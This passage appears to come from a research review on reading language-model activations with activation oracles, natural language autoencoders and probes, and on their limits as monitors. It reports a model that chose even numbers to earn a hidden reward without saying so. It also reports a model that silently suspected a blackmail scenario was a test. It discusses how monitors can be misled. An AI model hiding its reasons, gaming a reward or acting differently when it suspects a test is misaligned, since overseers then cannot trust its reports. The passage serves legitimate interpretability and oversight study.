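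Asking the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. One oracle's average rating was higher when its answer was wrong. In two samples from a model hiding the word "blue", that oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often each answer came back worked much better, with the right answer appearing 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%.

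The best method gave the oracle the 20 possible secret words and compared the probability of each. This improved accuracy, and in some cases more than doubled it. Torrielli and colleagues explain that when the oracle answers freely, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the actual secret word. In the vault, this method would help only if people had already thought of the right explanation, such as "a screen in front of the camera". Otherwise, the oracle would have to choose among wrong answers.

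### Explanations that have to reconstruct the activations

The oracle's training questions have known answers, which limits what it can learn to report. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method whose main training doesn't need such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks together. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a paragraph z, and a reconstructor R has to recover h from the paragraph alone. They are trained to minimise

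‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a sample from V(h)

If the paragraph leaves out something that h contains, the reconstruction should suffer.

This loss doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first trained both networks on summaries of the text before each activation, written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and the main training raised this to 60–80%. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point helped keep the paragraphs readable. Paraphrasing the paragraphs or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the two networks probably weren't relying on a code hidden in the wording.

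Researchers can also use the paragraphs to change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the couplet about the carrot, the paragraph at the line break included the word "rabbit". They replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

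In another experiment, the effect of the edit is harder to explain as simply making a word more likely. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the paragraph and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers became much more common, even though the edit didn't name any number.

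The researchers also used the method to look for cases where the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the paragraphs described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check such reports against what the model actually believed, so they checked whether the frequency of the reports changed as expected. The reports were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

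A verbaliser could pass those two checks by recovering the text and forming its own opinion of it, since a person reading the transcripts would probably also become less suspicious as the transcripts became more realistic. In a third check, the researchers steered the model's activations towards or away from awareness of a test, and the reports changed as expected. This check is less open to the same objection, but steering could also affect the verbaliser directly by adding a signal for "test" to the activations it reads.

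The paragraphs contain many false details. For a text about Korean royal records, one paragraph named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes or recurred across several tokens. Removing a true claim from a paragraph usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

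### Good reconstruction, poor testimony

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can show that the paragraphs mean what they appear to mean. If the verbaliser swapped the words "diamond" and "screen" everywhere and the reconstructor swapped them back, the score would stay the same, but the paragraphs would mislead readers.

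Denamganaï also tested whether real paragraphs help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations with each of two open models, a generator wrote a short true account and several fluent versions with one or two false claims. A language model judge then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. Scores were scaled so that 0% was the judge's result with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% was a perfect ranking. With the transcript, the judge scored 92–100%. With the paragraphs, it scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, even though readers could usually tell which conversation a paragraph described. With an activation oracle's answers, it scored 19%, although the oracle had to answer a generic request without seeing the accounts.

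An overseer could settle all of these cases from the transcript, without the activations. Denamganaï therefore also gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints and asked whether the hint was the reason for the option a model picked, which the transcript can't show. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it was. A linear probe could recover this information from the activations, but judges recovered little of it from the paragraphs, which never mentioned the hint, or from the output of an activation oracle.

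Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless considers such tools worth using. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that the company's production monitors are starting to build on it. The team is interested partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. But Lindsey adds that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

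### Many readings that fit the same labels

The researchers could check their reporters' answers because they knew the sums, the secret words and the contents of the conversations. A well-informed person would have given the same answers, so none of these results directly rules out that the reporters are human simulators, which report what a human observer would believe.

In the quirky models, the probe contradicted the network's wrong answers, but the experiment tested whether a probe follows the truth or the network's output, not whether it becomes a direct translator or a human simulator. On Alice's prompts, "25 + 31 = 66" is labelled false although Bob would accept it, so the training penalises any probe that reports what Bob believes, whereas correct labels in the vault never penalise a human simulator.

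Learning from labels also has a more general problem. A reporter has to connect words such as "diamond" with something in the predictor's activations, and training rewards any connection that makes the labelled answers come out true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation, and the objects in that interpretation can be numbers that have nothing to do with the intended subject. A sufficiently flexible reporter could work out what the labellers would say, then find a way of reading the activations that makes it true. Its answers would be those of a human simulator, even though it would in a sense be reading the predictor.

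The same thing can happen with linear probes. Mallen and colleagues trained their probes on at most 4,000 examples, and the two 7-billion-weight models they used have 4,096 activations per token in each layer. With that many adjustable weights and no penalty on their size, a linear probe can generally fit any labels, including random ones. A perfect fit to the training labels would therefore not be evidence that the probe had found the truth.

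The best reply is that these probes also worked on examples they hadn't been fitted to. Simple probes fitted to Alice's easy questions recovered most of the gap on Bob's hard ones, where the network's output barely tracks the truth. There would be no reason to expect this from an arbitrary reading of Alice's questions. Similarly, the propositional probes' binding directions were found with countries but also worked for foods and occupations. When a simple rule transfers this well, the network's own structure probably explains much of its success. The reply is weaker for activation oracles, which have billions of weights and could produce an answer from information stored in them instead of from the activations.

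Transfer is much better evidence against arbitrary readings than against human simulation. A model trained on human writing probably represents something like "what a competent person would say". This property is also orderly, so a probe for it would transfer from easy sums to hard ones just as a probe for truth would. The Othello networks that partly grouped boards by their legal moves illustrate that a learner may favour a familiar distinction over the one people want.

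To separate the two, researchers would have to train a reporter only where the truth and an observer's belief agree, then test it where they differ. Mallen and colleagues describe earlier work by Fabien Roger and colleagues that used a similar split. The networks learned to predict several measurements of an outcome, and the probes were trained only on cases where the measurements were accurate. But those networks weren't trained on the true outcome, so they may not have represented it as well as a capable predictor would. The quirky models were trained on the truth, and researchers could apply the same split to them by training a probe only on questions where Alice and Bob agree. If the probe's output then matched Alice's answers wherever the two disagreed, that would be much stronger evidence for a direct translator than the 89% figure.
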